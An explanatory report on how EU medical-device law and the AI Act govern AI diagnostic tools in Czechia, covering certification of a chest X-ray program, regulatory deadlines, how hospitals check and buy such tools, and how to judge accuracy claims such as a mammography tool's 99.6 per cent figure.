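Two EU regulations, the MDR and the AI Act, determine whether a company may sell an AI tool. The Czech health ministry does not decide this, and its unfinished installation guideline is about tools already on sale. A program that flags abnormal chest X-rays needs a CE mark, by which its maker declares that it meets EU rules. The maker generally needs a certificate from a notified body first. Once the program has the mark, the company can sell it anywhere in the EU, and no national ministry may demand a second approval. From 2 August 2028, new programs of this kind will also have to meet the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

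### A chest X-ray program on its way to market

Suppose a small Czech company has trained a neural network that sorts chest X-rays into probably normal and probably abnormal and highlights the suspicious spot. The company first has to write down the program's intended purpose, including who should use it and on which patients. Under the MDR, the label, instructions and sales material all count towards that purpose. A narrow purpose, such as "points out possible lung nodules in adults for a radiologist to check", needs less evidence than "detects lung disease", but it covers fewer uses. With the narrow purpose, a hospital that ran the program on children's X-rays would be using it outside its declared purpose.

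The program qualifies as medical device software because it has a medical purpose and creates new information about an individual patient. Software that only counts how many X-rays a department took last month does not qualify.

The company then works out the tool's risk class. The MDR has four classes: I (lowest risk), IIa, IIb and III (highest risk). Under Rule 11 of its Annex VIII, the class of software depends on the harm that could follow from a decision made with the software's help.

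| What the software's information is used for | Class | Notified body needed |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that may cause death or irreversible harm to health | III | Yes |
| Decisions that may cause serious harm to health or an operation | IIb | Yes |
| Other decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa | Yes |
| None of these, and no monitoring of the body's processes | I | Usually not |

Read literally, the rule would put nearly every chest X-ray program in class III, because a patient can die of a missed tumour. Under guidance agreed by the national authorities, which is less strict, the class also depends on how much the decision relies on the software. A program that helps a radiologist choose which image to open first tends to fall into class IIa or IIb, while one that diagnoses a life-threatening condition on its own could fall into class III. The same neural network can therefore be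 classified differently depending on what its maker intends it to do.

For the clinical evaluation, the company collects evidence that the program is safe and works as claimed. For software, this involves showing that what it detects is connected with the disease, that it processes the images correctly, and that it gives accurate answers for the intended patients. The company can often do much of this with stored X-rays whose correct diagnosis is known. If those data are not enough, the company has to run a clinical investigation. A program can therefore be certified on good evidence that it finds abnormalities, without any evidence that it helps patients live longer.

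The notified body audits the company's quality management and examines its technical documentation. For classes IIa and IIb, it may examine the documentation for only a sample of a company's devices, but this doesn't help a company with one product. Volný, the minister's adviser, said in the University of Ostrava's *Patients Often Come in with a Printed Output from a Chatbot* that certifiers look at whether a product is comparable with human experts and whether its maker has tested it adequately. The MDR requires that a device's benefits outweigh its risks, judged against the current state of medicine, but sets no fixed standard such as "as good as a radiologist".

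If the notified body is satisfied, it issues a certificate for up to five years, and the company signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. A four-digit number after the mark identifies the notified body. A mark without a number means that only the maker has vouched for the product, which is normal for class I but is a reason to question a program that looks for tumours.

The MDR replaced older rules under which makers could put much more software in the lowest class, class I. The transition is still running and, according to MedTech Dive, ends in 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk class. A maker that declared its software class I before the MDR applied may still be selling it legally without a notified body's certificate, if it met the conditions for the transition and has not significantly changed the product. Two chest X-ray programs on a hospital's shortlist may therefore have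 passed very different checks.

Before selling the program, the company also registers itself and its product in EUDAMED, the EU's device database. SÚKL then supervises the product on the Czech market and can inspect, demand documents and order a dangerous product off the market. The maker must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if a patient has died or unexpectedly suffered serious harm.

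Incident reporting works better for broken infusion pumps than for image-reading programs. If a program's instructions give a miss rate of 10 in every 100 abnormal X-rays, a single missed tumour does not show that anything has gone wrong. The EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) requires makers to report a significant increase in misses, such as a rise from 10 to 15 per 100. But makers usually can't count the misses without help from hospitals, where the correct diagnosis is eventually made.

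### Twelve to eighteen months

Volný said certification takes about 12 to 18 months and that the aim was six months or less. This is a rough estimate from one well-placed adviser, who did not say whether he counts from the application or from the start of the paperwork.

Volný also said that certification bodies need enough staff who understand AI. The ministry has little control over this. As of October 2025, 51 notified bodies were designated under the EU's rules for medical devices, MedTech Dive reported. A Czech company that applies to one abroad waits in the same queue as other applicants. Even Czech notified bodies are designated by another office, ÚNMZ, which deals with technical standards and testing. The ministry can't order a notified body in another country to work faster, but it could help Czech companies prepare better documents, which might save a round or two of questions.

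### How the AI Act applies to the same program

Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws listed in Section A of the act's Annex I, and that product needs an independent assessment before sale. These laws include the MDR. The chest X-ray program meets both conditions because it is a class IIa or IIb medical device, which needs a notified body. By setting the program's class under the MDR, Rule 11 therefore also determines, in effect, whether the AI Act's strictest duties apply.

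Software that shortens MRI examinations is harder to classify if it is built into the scanner. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, states that AI meant solely to improve performance or efficiency has no safety function. A scanner maker could therefore argue that its software is not a safety component. But the new definition of a safety component also includes any component whose failure endangers health, as would happen if the software erased a small tumour from the image. This argument does not apply if another company sells the software separately as a medical device, because the software is then a product in its own right.

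Most of the high-risk duties fall on the maker. (The AI Act calls the maker a "provider", the word that Czech health law uses for a hospital.) The maker must:

- manage risks throughout the system's life
- use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and check them for bias
- keep technical documentation and build in automatic logs
- tell users how accurate the system is and where its limits lie
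- design it so that people can oversee it
- show that it is accurate, robust and secure against attack
- monitor it after sale.

A good device maker already does much of this under the MDR, which also requires risk management, documentation and monitoring. The AI Act's biggest addition is probably its requirements for data. If the Czech company trained its network on images from one Prague hospital with one brand of X-ray machine, it must examine whether those images represent the patients and machines of a district hospital in Moravia.

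A single integrated assessment covers both laws, according to Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, so the company will not need two separate certificates. Some duties may also be reduced. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where device law already gives equivalent protection, so that the corresponding parts of the AI Act need not apply in full. Until it does, a manufacturer cannot know exactly what it will have to prove.

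### The new dates

The high-risk duties for medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028. They were due on 2 August 2027, but the July amendment, known as the digital omnibus on AI, delayed them by a year. The European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Before the AI Act was passed, the Czech government had proposed postponing some of the duties by two years, but the other member states refused, according to a Czech briefing by I-STAR.

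| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Rules on transparency begin to apply, for example for chatbots |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which duties overlap with device law |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for listed uses of AI, such as emergency triage of patients |
| 27 January 2028 | Existing notified bodies lose their temporary power to assess high-risk AI |
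| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI medical devices that need a notified body |

Notified bodies designated under the MDR may assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. This period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties start. After that, the bodies will also need a designation under the AI Act, which Team-NB had warned might be unavoidable. The omnibus provides for a single application and a joint assessment to make this easier. But if few bodies have the new designation by mid-2028, certification could take longer than 18 months, the top of Volný's range.

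If a maker has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the high-risk duties begin, it can keep selling that model without meeting them as long as the design stays unchanged. If the design changes significantly, all the duties apply.

This gives makers a reason to hurry. If certification takes 18 months, a company that applies in January 2027 can expect its certificate in July 2028 and may just make a first sale in time. One that applies in March 2027 would finish in September 2028 and have to comply with the AI Act from the start. After August 2028, the grace period also gives the maker of an older program a reason to put off improving it. A hospital buying in 2029 may be choosing between a new program that meets the AI Act and an older one that does not have to, both with a valid CE mark.

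The ministry's strategy covers 2026–2029, but the AI Act's high-risk duties will not apply to new medical devices until August 2028, well over halfway through that period. Until then, most of the requirements for these devices will come from the MDR.

### The dispute over moving devices out of the AI Act

The omnibus postponed the duties but kept medical devices under them, after a dispute that has since resumed. On 26 March 2026 the European Parliament voted by a large majority to move the MDR from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B, as Medical Device Network reported. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to products in Section B. Their makers follow their own sector's law, and the EU is supposed to add corresponding requirements to it. The political agreement of 7 May applied this approach to machinery but not to medical devices. MedTech Europe, an industry association,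 was disappointed because it had wanted a single route through device law (*AI Act deal lands*, 2026).

A second proposal could still bring the move about. On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of the MDR that would also change the AI Act's Annex I. *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (Simmons & Simmons, 2026) noted that devices might then no longer be subject to the high-risk requirements. On the usual reading, which Trevino sums up in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, the revision would also loosen classification for certain devices, end fixed five-year recertification and make timelines at notified bodies more predictable.

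Supporters of the revision can point out that small and medium-sized firms make up around 90 per cent of the medical technology industry, according to the proposal published by the Council of the EU. A second layer of paperwork is a heavier burden for a start-up with ten employees than for Siemens. Predictable deadlines would also do more to achieve Volný's six-month aim than any rules a Czech ministry could write.

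TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies, warned against the move in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), published as EU health ministers met on 30 September. Some of its members earn money by certifying devices, so they have a commercial interest in more independent checks. Team-NB, whose members have the same interest, was less concerned about the choice of section. It argued that the requirements for developers would have been the same either way, because the EU would have transferred them into the MDR.

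Team-NB's argument depends on the AI requirements being moved into medical device law on time. For machinery, the omnibus obliges the Commission to write the AI requirements into machinery law, and they have to apply by 2 August 2028. Medical devices would need an equally firm obligation. Without one, the AI Act could stop applying to them before device law contained any replacement requirements, and neither law would require anyone to check the Prague company's training data for bias.

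Looser classification under the MDR could have a similar effect, though less visibly. If a revised Rule 11 put a program in class I, the program would normally need no independent check by a notified body. It would then also fail the second condition of Article 6(1), so the high-risk duties would no longer apply.

As of early December 2026, none of this is law. The European Parliament's health committee set its position on the revision on 3 December, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. The TÜV-Verband complained the same day that the committee had missed a chance to improve patient safety. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still have to agree on a text. They disagreed about Section B only seven months ago, so a maker planning a product for 2028 would be safer assuming that the current arrangement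 will stay.

### The missing Czech act

Czechia still needs a law specifying which offices enforce the AI Act and what fines they may impose. The government approved a plan for this on 28 May 2025, I-STAR reported, and a draft act followed that year. The draft divides supervision among existing offices, including the Czech Telecommunication Office (ČTÚ), the central bank and the data protection office. ČTÚ's leaflet *AI Act v ČR* promises a minimal law that adds no Czech duties to the European ones.

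The act is late. In the August *Legal News for Businesses in the Czech Republic*, Dohnal (2026) told companies that the new transparency rules applied even if Czech legislation was missing. Parliament does not appear to have passed the act since.

SÚKL will probably supervise medical AI. The AI Act assigns supervision of high-risk AI in a regulated product to the authority that already supervises the product, unless the member state chooses another authority and makes sure the two coordinate. This is sensible because the same inspectors can then examine both the medical and AI parts of a program. But SÚKL will need people who can judge training data and software tests, and notified bodies and companies are trying to hire the same people.

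The delay does little harm to the supervision of AI devices for now, since the high-risk duties start only in August 2028. It matters more for rules that already apply, such as the ban on certain practices, because no office has clear powers to enforce them and compliance depends mainly on goodwill.

### Tools that fall outside or fit badly

General chatbots fall outside the MDR because their makers do not declare a medical purpose for them. Volný instead said it was because ordinary language models are not trained primarily on medical data. That is a good reason for doctors to be wary of them, but it does not decide whether the MDR applies. A model trained only on medical textbooks would not be a medical device if its maker sold it as an exam trainer for students. Volný also mentioned ChatGPT Health, a version of the chatbot for health questions, which at the time was available only in the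 United States because European rules are stricter. The closer such a product comes to advising a particular patient on a particular illness, the harder it is to keep it outside the MDR.

Administrative tools are usually neither medical devices nor high-risk AI. The main exception is triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. Chambers notes that triage systems can be high-risk even if they are not medical devices. It adds that it is unclear whether this covers triage in ordinary hospital emergency departments or only in disasters with many injured. The duties for this group begin in December 2027, so a hospital planning to buy a triage system has until then to find out whether they apply.

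Hospitals may also build their own medical software without a notified body or a CE mark. The MDR allows this if the hospital has a suitable quality management system, documents the software, publishes a declaration about it and does not pass it on to another legal entity. The software must still meet the regulation's general safety requirements, and the hospital must justify why no equivalent device on the market would meet its patients' needs. This is difficult for chest X-rays, where several companies already sell programs, and easier for a rare childhood disease that no company considers worth developing software for.

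Regions own many Czech hospitals, and the effect of the ban on passing software on depends on how a region organises them. If one regional company runs five hospitals, all five can use a program that one of them built. If the region has set up five separate companies, each hospital would have to build its own program or somebody would have to get the existing one certified. Because home-made software needs no independent assessment, it also seems to fall outside the AI Act's high-risk class. Software that may have been written by two doctors and a doctoral student would therefore get the least outside scrutiny, although its developers work in the hospital where its mistakes would show up.

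The law allows models that keep learning after approval, but its rules are designed for products that stay the same. If the chest X-ray program retrained itself every night on each hospital's latest images, 20 hospitals would have 20 different programs after a month, and the notified body would have examined none of them. Under the MDR, the maker needs the notified body's approval for changes that could affect safety or performance. The AI Act is more flexible and does not require a new assessment for changes that the maker planned and documented in advance and that the original assessment covered.

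Makers can avoid the problem by freezing the model. They collect new images, retrain the network in their own offices, test it and release it as a new version. This is slower, and the program may suit a particular hospital less well. But everyone knows which version read a given X-ray, which helps a lot when somebody has to find out why it missed a tumour. The ministry still considers learning algorithms an open question, so a hospital offered such an algorithm should ask what can change without the maker's approval.

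### What is left for the ministry

Member states may not block or restrict the sale of devices that comply with the MDR, except where the regulation allows it. The ministry therefore can't require a Czech licence for AI, a Czech clinical trial or a minimum accuracy as a condition of sale. It also has to be careful with its own technical rules, because other member states can comment and object through the Commission's database of national technical rules. The database includes one Czech draft amendment to the act on medical devices, *Zákon, kterým se mění zákon č. 375/2022 Sb* (2026). Another amendment, which had its first reading on 24 June, is about advertising, according to a July list of bills by Ministerstvo zdravotnictví (2026).

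The MDR leaves the organisation, delivery and financing of healthcare to the member states. Czechia can decide which health workers may use a device, what a hospital has to check before using it and whether public insurance pays for it. The conditions for payment can be far stricter than those for sale. For instance, insurers could refuse to pay for a certified chest X-ray program until its maker showed that it worked on Czech patients. The maker could still sell the program, but might find few buyers.

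The ministry can also make SÚKL better at supervising software and set up the promised sandboxes. The omnibus helps by extending the AI Act's rules on testing in real conditions to AI in medical devices, although a test on patients may still need approval as a clinical investigation. The Czech government also has a vote in the Council on the revised MDR, and its position on Rule 11 and Section B will affect Czech patients more than most measures the ministry could put in an action plan.

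## How a hospital checks, buys and installs an AI tool

Czechia has no central approval for all AI in healthcare, so each hospital decides whether to install a certified tool. According to the Ministry of Health (Ministerstvo zdravotnictví), a tool in practice goes through four checks: technical installation, cybersecurity, data protection and law. The ministry did not say which department should do each check or what document the check should produce.

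Under the Ministry of Health's clinical guideline, *Metodický pokyn poskytovatelům zdravotních služeb k problematice umělé inteligence pro klinickou praxi* (2025), staff may not start using an AI tool, even a free app, without management's permission. Every proposal should go through an internal approval process, and the data protection officer, the IT department and the cybersecurity manager must all approve the tool. The listed approvers do not include a doctor, although the process may include a review of the tool's clinical validation.

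IT departments already play a large part in hospitals' use of AI. Gřunděl's slides in Národní rada elektronického zdravotnictví's *7. jednání* (2025), from the national eHealth council's October 2025 meeting, break down the answers of the 33 hospitals that NCEZ surveyed. IT departments made up 49.1 per cent of the answers, "other departments" 21.8 per cent, and medical technology departments, which look after scanners and other devices, 12.7 per cent. These shares fit 27, 12 and 7 out of 55 answers. If each hospital named a department only once, IT was involved in 27 of the 33 hospitals and medical technology in seven. The slides refer to departments involved in using AI, so these shares don't show who decides whether to introduce a tool.

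### Two tools at Prague's General University Hospital

Prague's General University Hospital (Všeobecná fakultní nemocnice v Praze, VFN), which the ministry runs directly, had to answer a similar request in March. Its reply, *Poskytnutí informací podle zákona č. 106/1999 Sb., o svobodném přístupu k informacím* (2026), lists two AI tools that the hospital uses in medical imaging, both only to support diagnosis.

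Brainomix 360 Stroke looks for signs of ischaemic stroke, in which a blockage cuts off the blood supply to part of the brain. It runs in the cloud under a contract with the supplier. The hospital bought it by tender through the electronic platform TenderArena. Carebot AI CXR points out abnormal findings on chest X-rays. It is on loan from the supplier and runs on the hospital's own infrastructure.

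VFN said that staff may also use general software with AI functions, such as office and graphics programs, in a limited and mostly unsystematic way. The hospital does not systematically record these tools because they are not medical devices. But data protection law covers an AI summary of a meeting about a named patient as well as an X-ray, and a hospital cannot check tools it does not know about. VFN is also developing and testing automatic transcription for its telephone switchboard, where callers may well describe their illnesses.

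The requesters had asked for all documents on AI at the hospital. VFN estimated that several employees would need two to three weeks to find, collect and legally assess them, with help from six parts of the hospital. Much of that work would come from the breadth of the request and from checking for trade secrets. Even so, the estimate suggests that the hospital does not keep one complete file for each tool. Starting such files would be easy, since it has only two tools.

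### Technical installation

The IT and medical technology departments need to check whether the tool works with the hospital's equipment. For example, with a chest X-ray program, the X-ray machine sends the image to the hospital's image archive, which forwards a copy to the program. The program then has to attach its result to the right patient's image in the software the radiologist already uses. The departments can test this with old X-rays, including awkward cases such as two images of the same patient from the same day. The test should produce a signed record that gives the program's version, the machines it covers, how long it takes and what the radiologist sees if the program fails.

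AI that comes inside another product is the easiest to miss, because a hospital that buys a scanner may never decide separately on the AI inside it, and a later update may add more. When NCEZ asked hospitals how they connect AI, 16.9 per cent of the answers were that it came as part of another product, according to Národní rada elektronického zdravotnictví.

The connection can also depend on the supplier of the hospital's record system, which has no part in the purchase. Kajzar writes on Root.cz that a few suppliers dominate the Czech market for health information systems, that their customers find it hard to leave, and that they have little interest in open interfaces. A hospital may therefore sign a contract for an AI tool and only then learn that its record system supplier wants a large fee for the connection or can't start for six months. It should get the price and start date in writing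 before signing. Without a proper connection, doctors have to open a second program for every patient, and many will soon stop doing it.

### Cybersecurity

The cybersecurity manager checks what an attacker could reach through the tool and what would happen to patients if it stopped working. In March 2020 a cyberattack forced Brno University Hospital to postpone operations and send some patients elsewhere.

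A new cybersecurity act, Act 264/2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and implements the EU's NIS2 directive. Larger hospitals must register with NÚKIB, the national cybersecurity agency. They must also manage their cybersecurity risks, including those from suppliers, and report serious incidents, giving a first notice within 24 hours. The act sets stricter duties for some providers and lighter ones for others, depending mainly on their size and importance, and does not cover most small practices. A newly registered hospital has a year to introduce the security measures, so one that NÚKIB registered in February 2026 has until February 2027.

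The hospital adds the AI tool to its list of systems, writes a risk assessment and puts security conditions into the supplier's contract. The contract should cover who may connect to the tool remotely, how quickly the supplier must fix security holes and how soon it must report a break-in. If the supplier has three days to report a break-in, the hospital may find out too late to limit the damage.

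Software updates often cause conflict. A hospital's IT department wants to fix a security flaw at once, but it can't change the software of a certified medical device until the maker has tested the fix. The hospital and the maker need to agree in advance what the hospital may do in the meantime, such as disconnecting the tool from the internet.

The clinical guideline also counts a suspicious AI output as a security incident if it could affect someone's safety or rights, and staff should report it to their superior and the cybersecurity manager. For medical devices, the Ministry of Health advises the cybersecurity manager to consult the medical technology and IT departments and possibly the data protection officer. None of them can judge whether a program has missed a tumour, so a hospital that adapts the guideline should add the head of the department that uses the tool to the people consulted.

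### Data protection

A data protection impact assessment is a written analysis of what a planned use of personal data could do to the people concerned. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires one before the processing starts if the risk to people is likely to be high. Large-scale use of health data is one of the regulation's own examples, so a hospital that plans to run thousands of scans through a new AI tool will normally need an assessment. It has four parts, which for a cloud-based stroke tool could look like this:

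- **Description:** the hospital sends CT scans of the head to the supplier's servers in a named country, and the supplier deletes them after 30 days.
- **Necessity:** the tool needs the scan and perhaps the patient's age, but a code can replace the name and birth number.
- **Risks to patients:** somebody could steal the scans, or the tool could attach a result to the wrong person.
- **Measures:** the hospital encrypts the connection, keeps the key to the codes and checks that the supplier really deletes the scans.

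The data protection officer advises, but the hospital is responsible for the result. If a high risk remains despite the measures, the hospital must consult the Czech data protection office before it starts. The office has up to eight weeks to respond, and can take six more in complicated cases.

The hospital also needs a data processing agreement, under which the supplier may use the data only on the hospital's instructions. Negotiations can stall if the supplier wants to keep the images to train the next version of its tool. That would serve the supplier's own purpose and need its own legal basis, so it is simplest to negotiate it separately from the purchase. A hospital that writes the assessment after signing the contract may discover a problem when it can no longer demand a change.

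### In the cloud or inside the hospital

The clinical guideline's closing principles prohibit staff from entering patients' personal data into public, unverified or cloud AI systems. Taken literally, this would rule out VFN's stroke tool and the most common way of connecting AI in NCEZ's survey. The next principle allows staff to use only systems that the hospital has approved and secured, so Ministerstvo zdravotnictví presumably meant to ban only cloud services that nobody in the hospital has checked. A hospital that copies the text should add this limit explicitly.

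| | Cloud service | System inside the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patient data | Leave the hospital, at least in coded form | Stay inside, unless the supplier can reach them remotely |
| Equipment | Supplier's servers | Hospital's own server, often with a powerful graphics card |
| Updates | Supplier can install them for all customers at once | Hospital can usually choose the date |
| Typical failure | Internet connection or supplier's service | Hospital's server or network |
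| Main demand on staff | Supervising the supplier | Running and securing the system |

A small hospital with two IT workers may be safer with a good cloud service than with its own server that nobody has time to maintain. A cloud service can also show the same scan to a specialist elsewhere, which helps with strokes because smaller hospitals often send patients to a stroke centre. But stroke treatment is urgent, so doctors must be able to continue without the tool if the connection fails. A local system can still expose patient data if the supplier's technicians connect remotely to repair it, so the hospital has to control what they can see and copy.

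### Law and the nine-month contract

The hospital's lawyers check that the tool has the right certificate and that the hospital plans to use it for its declared purpose. Only the maker can determine whether software is a medical device, so the hospital has to ask the maker. If the answer is unclear, the Ministry of Health recommends treating the software as a device and verifying its certification. From August 2028 the lawyers will also have to consider the AI Act's duties for organisations that use high-risk medical devices. *Obligations of healthcare providers when using artificial intelligence systems* analyses these duties, which include following the maker's instructions, appointing competent people to oversee the system and keeping its logs.

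The results of all four checks go into the contract, which helps explain why it can take up to nine months, as Gřunděl said. Data protection and cybersecurity cause most of the delay. He was speaking at an event held by Carebot, Týden.cz reported. The company would benefit from faster contracts, but Gřunděl works for the ministry and has less reason to exaggerate. He gave no average.

A slow contract negotiation can add nine months to the 12 to 18 months that Volný estimated for certification, for a total of 21 to 27 months before the hospital trains any staff. If the maker releases a new version during the negotiations, the hospital also has to check whether its assessments and test records still apply.

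Some of the delay is useful. Two months of negotiation are worthwhile if the hospital secures a ban on training AI with its patients' data, but much less so if lawyers on both sides spend them rewording a clause that another hospital settled last year.

### Tenders and free loans

State and regional hospitals buy AI under the Public Procurement Act. Private hospitals generally don't have to follow it, except for some subsidised purchases. Above a threshold of a few million crowns, a public hospital must run a formal procurement procedure. Below it, the hospital can buy more simply but still has to treat suppliers fairly. To value a contract with no end date, the hospital counts four years of fees, so a licence that costs 100,000 crowns a month, or 1.2 million a year, counts as 4.8 million.

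If a hospital writes its tender by copying the technical description of a product its doctors already like, it may unknowingly exclude better products. It can instead describe the task, such as finding blocked arteries on its own CT scans within a set number of minutes, and have each bidder process the same anonymised images.

A free loan avoids most of this. The act covers only contracts for payment, so a loan falls outside it if the hospital gives nothing valuable in return. A promise to buy the tool later, or permission to train on patients' images, could count as payment. The Ministry of Health directs people looking for hospitals' AI contracts to the public register of contracts, but a contract must be published there only if it is worth more than 50,000 crowns, so a free loan may never appear.

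It makes sense for a hospital to borrow an AI tool, because it can try the tool on its own machines before paying and insurers cover almost no AI. But a loan can make the hospital dependent on the supplier. Suppose a hospital borrows a chest X-ray program for a year, connects it to the archive and trains 20 doctors. If a new connection and new training would cost 300,000 crowns, a competitor's price has to be at least that much lower to match the lender's offer. The doctors will also prefer the program they know, and the lender has had a year to see where it fails in that hospital. Unless the hospital has prepared for the tender, the lender is almost certain to win it.

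A hospital can reduce this risk by borrowing two competing programs at once and comparing them on the same X-rays. The loan agreement should have an end date and no duty to buy, and borrowed programs should go through the same four checks as purchased ones. Všeobecná fakultní nemocnice v Praze did not disclose the terms or length of its loan, so outsiders can't tell how well the hospital is protected.

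If an AI program has no CE mark, a hospital may try it on patients only in a clinical investigation or performance study that SÚKL has authorised. A supplier that suggests an informal trial of such a program in the emergency department is in effect asking the hospital to join a clinical investigation.

### The strategy's four criteria

Under the ministry's strategy, hospitals are to choose technologies by their clinical benefit, safety, cost and protection of patient data, according to Domácí Politika. These criteria only partly match the four checks, which cover ease of installation, security, legality and data protection but not clinical benefit or cost.

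The published summary doesn't give the criteria any weights. A hospital may have to choose between a program that finds more tumours and one that costs half as much and keeps all images inside the building. A sensible approach is to set a minimum for safety and data protection, reject any program below it, and compare the benefit and cost of the rest. The cost should include the connection, the server, training and doctors' time. If a program raises 95 false alarms per 1,000 X-rays and a doctor needs two minutes to dismiss each one, doctors at a hospital with 50,000 X-rays a year will spend about 158 hours a year on false alarms.

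### What a second hospital could reuse

According to the ministry, one hospital can now try out a tool successfully while the next has no common procedure for assessing its benefit and introducing it safely. The second hospital therefore repeats checks that will give the same result, because the certificate, the supplier's security documents and the published studies are the same for both hospitals. Much of the data protection impact assessment is the same too, and the GDPR allows a single assessment for similar processing with similar risks.

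Ten hospitals that each spent nine months on a contract for the same tool would spend 90 months in total. This would fall to 36 months if the other nine could adapt the first hospital's contract in three months each. The ministry has published no estimate of the actual time saved.

Gřunděl told Národní rada elektronického zdravotnictví that the AGEL hospital in Nový Jičín had introduced AI more than 12 times in clinical practice and three times in administration, making it the Czech leader. Its files could save a district hospital a lot of work on its first purchase, but trade secrecy may prevent it from sharing them. VFN wrote that contracts and test results from its joint projects with companies may be secret, and that the companies had not agreed to their release. Hospitals that want to share results therefore need a contract clause that allows it. According to the University of Ostrava,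 the partners in the July memorandum agreed to work on validating the quality and safety of AI tools. They could keep a shared file on each product.

There is also a case for leaving checks to each hospital. X-ray machines of different brands or ages produce slightly different images, so a program that did well in one hospital may do worse in another. The effect of a false alarm also depends on the staff. It is a small nuisance to an experienced radiologist, but a junior doctor alone at night may order an unnecessary CT scan because of it.

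Kajzar warns on Root.cz that a model trained on patients of American university clinics may fail in Czech primary care, where patients' habits and demography are different. Even a program that is equally accurate everywhere can be less useful where fewer X-rays are abnormal, because a larger share of its alarms are false. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of abnormal X-rays and correctly clears 90 per cent of normal ones. In a hospital where 300 of every 1,000 X-rays are abnormal, it raises 270 correct alarms and 70 false ones. In a clinic where only 50 of every 1,000 are abnormal, it raises 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about two in three are wrong. Kajzar also notes that too many false alarms make radiologists do less work and make more mistakes.

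If a central office wrongly approved a program, every hospital could install it, whereas separate checks would give someone a chance to notice the mistake. It would probably be best for hospitals to share the work of checking the product, and for each to test how it performs on its own site. Small hospitals would gain most from the shared work but are the least able to do the local test, so they may need help from a larger hospital or their region.

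### A checklist for installation

A hospital could take the steps in this order, which puts the cheap questions that can rule a tool out near the start.

1. Write down the problem the tool should solve, and name a doctor who is responsible for the project.
2. List the AI the hospital already has, including functions in scanners and office programs. One of them may already do the job.
3. Get the certificate, the declaration of conformity and the instructions, and compare the declared purpose with the planned use.
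4. Ask for evidence of benefit to patients, and add up the full cost over four years.
5. Get a written price and date for the connection from the suppliers of the image archive and the record system.
6. Finish the impact assessment and the cybersecurity risk assessment before signing anything. The head of the department that will use the tool should sign off on it too, alongside the data protection officer, IT and the cybersecurity manager.
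7. Hold the tender, or agree on a loan with an end date. The contract should cover security incidents, new versions, the use of data for training, the sharing of test results, and the return or deletion of data at the end.
8. Test the tool on the hospital's own old images. Then run it for a few weeks on new ones without showing doctors the results, and compare these with the doctors' findings.
9. Train users before they get access, then every year and after any update that changes how the tool works.
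10. Monitor the tool every month. Useful figures are the share of images it marks as abnormal, the known misses, the false alarms and the outages. A sudden rise from 12 to 20 per cent marked as abnormal could mean a new version, a new X-ray machine or a flu epidemic, and somebody has to find out which. The clinical guideline also recommends regular meetings about disputed cases and regular feedback to the maker.
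11. Decide who can switch the tool off at any hour, for what reasons and how work continues without it, and rehearse this before the launch. Doctors must be able to see that the tool is off, or they may take an X-ray without a warning for one that the program has cleared.

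## How to test whether a tool helps patients

A hospital can complete all four checks on an AI tool without learning whether the tool helps patients, even though clinical benefit is one of the strategy's criteria. Evidence of benefit has several levels, each harder to reach than the last.

| Level | Question in breast screening |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on stored images | Does the tool recognise cancer on old mammograms whose diagnosis is known? |
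| Accuracy on local patients | Does it do as well on this hospital's machines and patients? |
| Effect on doctors' decisions | Do doctors who see its output find more cancers or order fewer needless examinations? |
| Effect on patients' health | Do fewer women fall ill with a cancer that screening missed? |
| Cost per result | How much does each of these improvements cost? |

A tool can do well at one level and fail at the next. It may flag only tumours the radiologist would have seen anyway, or the radiologist may dismiss a correct alarm.

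### Four measures of accuracy

- **Sensitivity** is the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of people without the disease whom the tool clears.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged people who really have the disease.
- **Negative predictive value** is the share of cleared people who really don't have it.

The two predictive values depend heavily on how common the disease is, and breast cancer is rare among women who come for screening. Daneš and Skovajsová (2024), in *Oficiální výsledky Národního programu mamografického screeningu v roce 2023*, counted 795,575 women screened in 2023 and 4,954 cancers found, or 6.2 per 1,000. Declaring all of these women healthy without looking at their images would have been correct about 99.4 per cent of the time.

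Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent. At the Czech rate, 1,000 women would divide up like this:

| | With cancer | Without cancer | Share of these results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags | 5.0 | 99.4 | 4.8% (positive predictive value) |
| Tool clears | 1.2 | 894.4 | 99.9% (negative predictive value) |

The tool misses one cancer in five, and about 95 of every 100 alarms are false, yet 99.9 per cent of its negative results are right. If this share, the negative predictive value, were 99.6 per cent and the specificity were the same, the tool would miss more than half of the cancers (3.6 of the 6.2).

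### The study behind 99.6 per cent

Týden.cz reported that when Carebot launched its mammography tool AI MMG in July 2026, its representative Matěj Misař said 99.6 per cent of the tool's negative results were later confirmed. The article names no study, but the figure matches one in *Diagnostic Performance of an AI System for Mammography Risk Assessment* (Kvak, Kvaková and Biroš, 2026), which used mammograms from the AGEL hospital in Nový Jičín.

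For the study, three senior breast radiologists assessed 338 consecutive screening examinations from January 2024. They couldn't agree on 29, which the study left out. Of the other 309, they considered eight suspicious. The published percentages imply that the tool rated seven of the eight as high risk, along with 43 of the 301 that were not suspicious. Of the remaining 259 examinations, which the tool rated lower, the radiologists found nothing suspicious in 258 (99.6 per cent).

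In this sample, calling every examination unsuspicious would have been right 97.4 per cent of the time, so the tool added something. But the sample included only eight suspicious examinations. If the tool had missed two of them instead of one, the negative predictive value would have fallen only to 99.2 per cent, while the sensitivity would have fallen from 87.5 to 75 per cent. The study's margin of error for sensitivity runs from 53 to 98 per cent.

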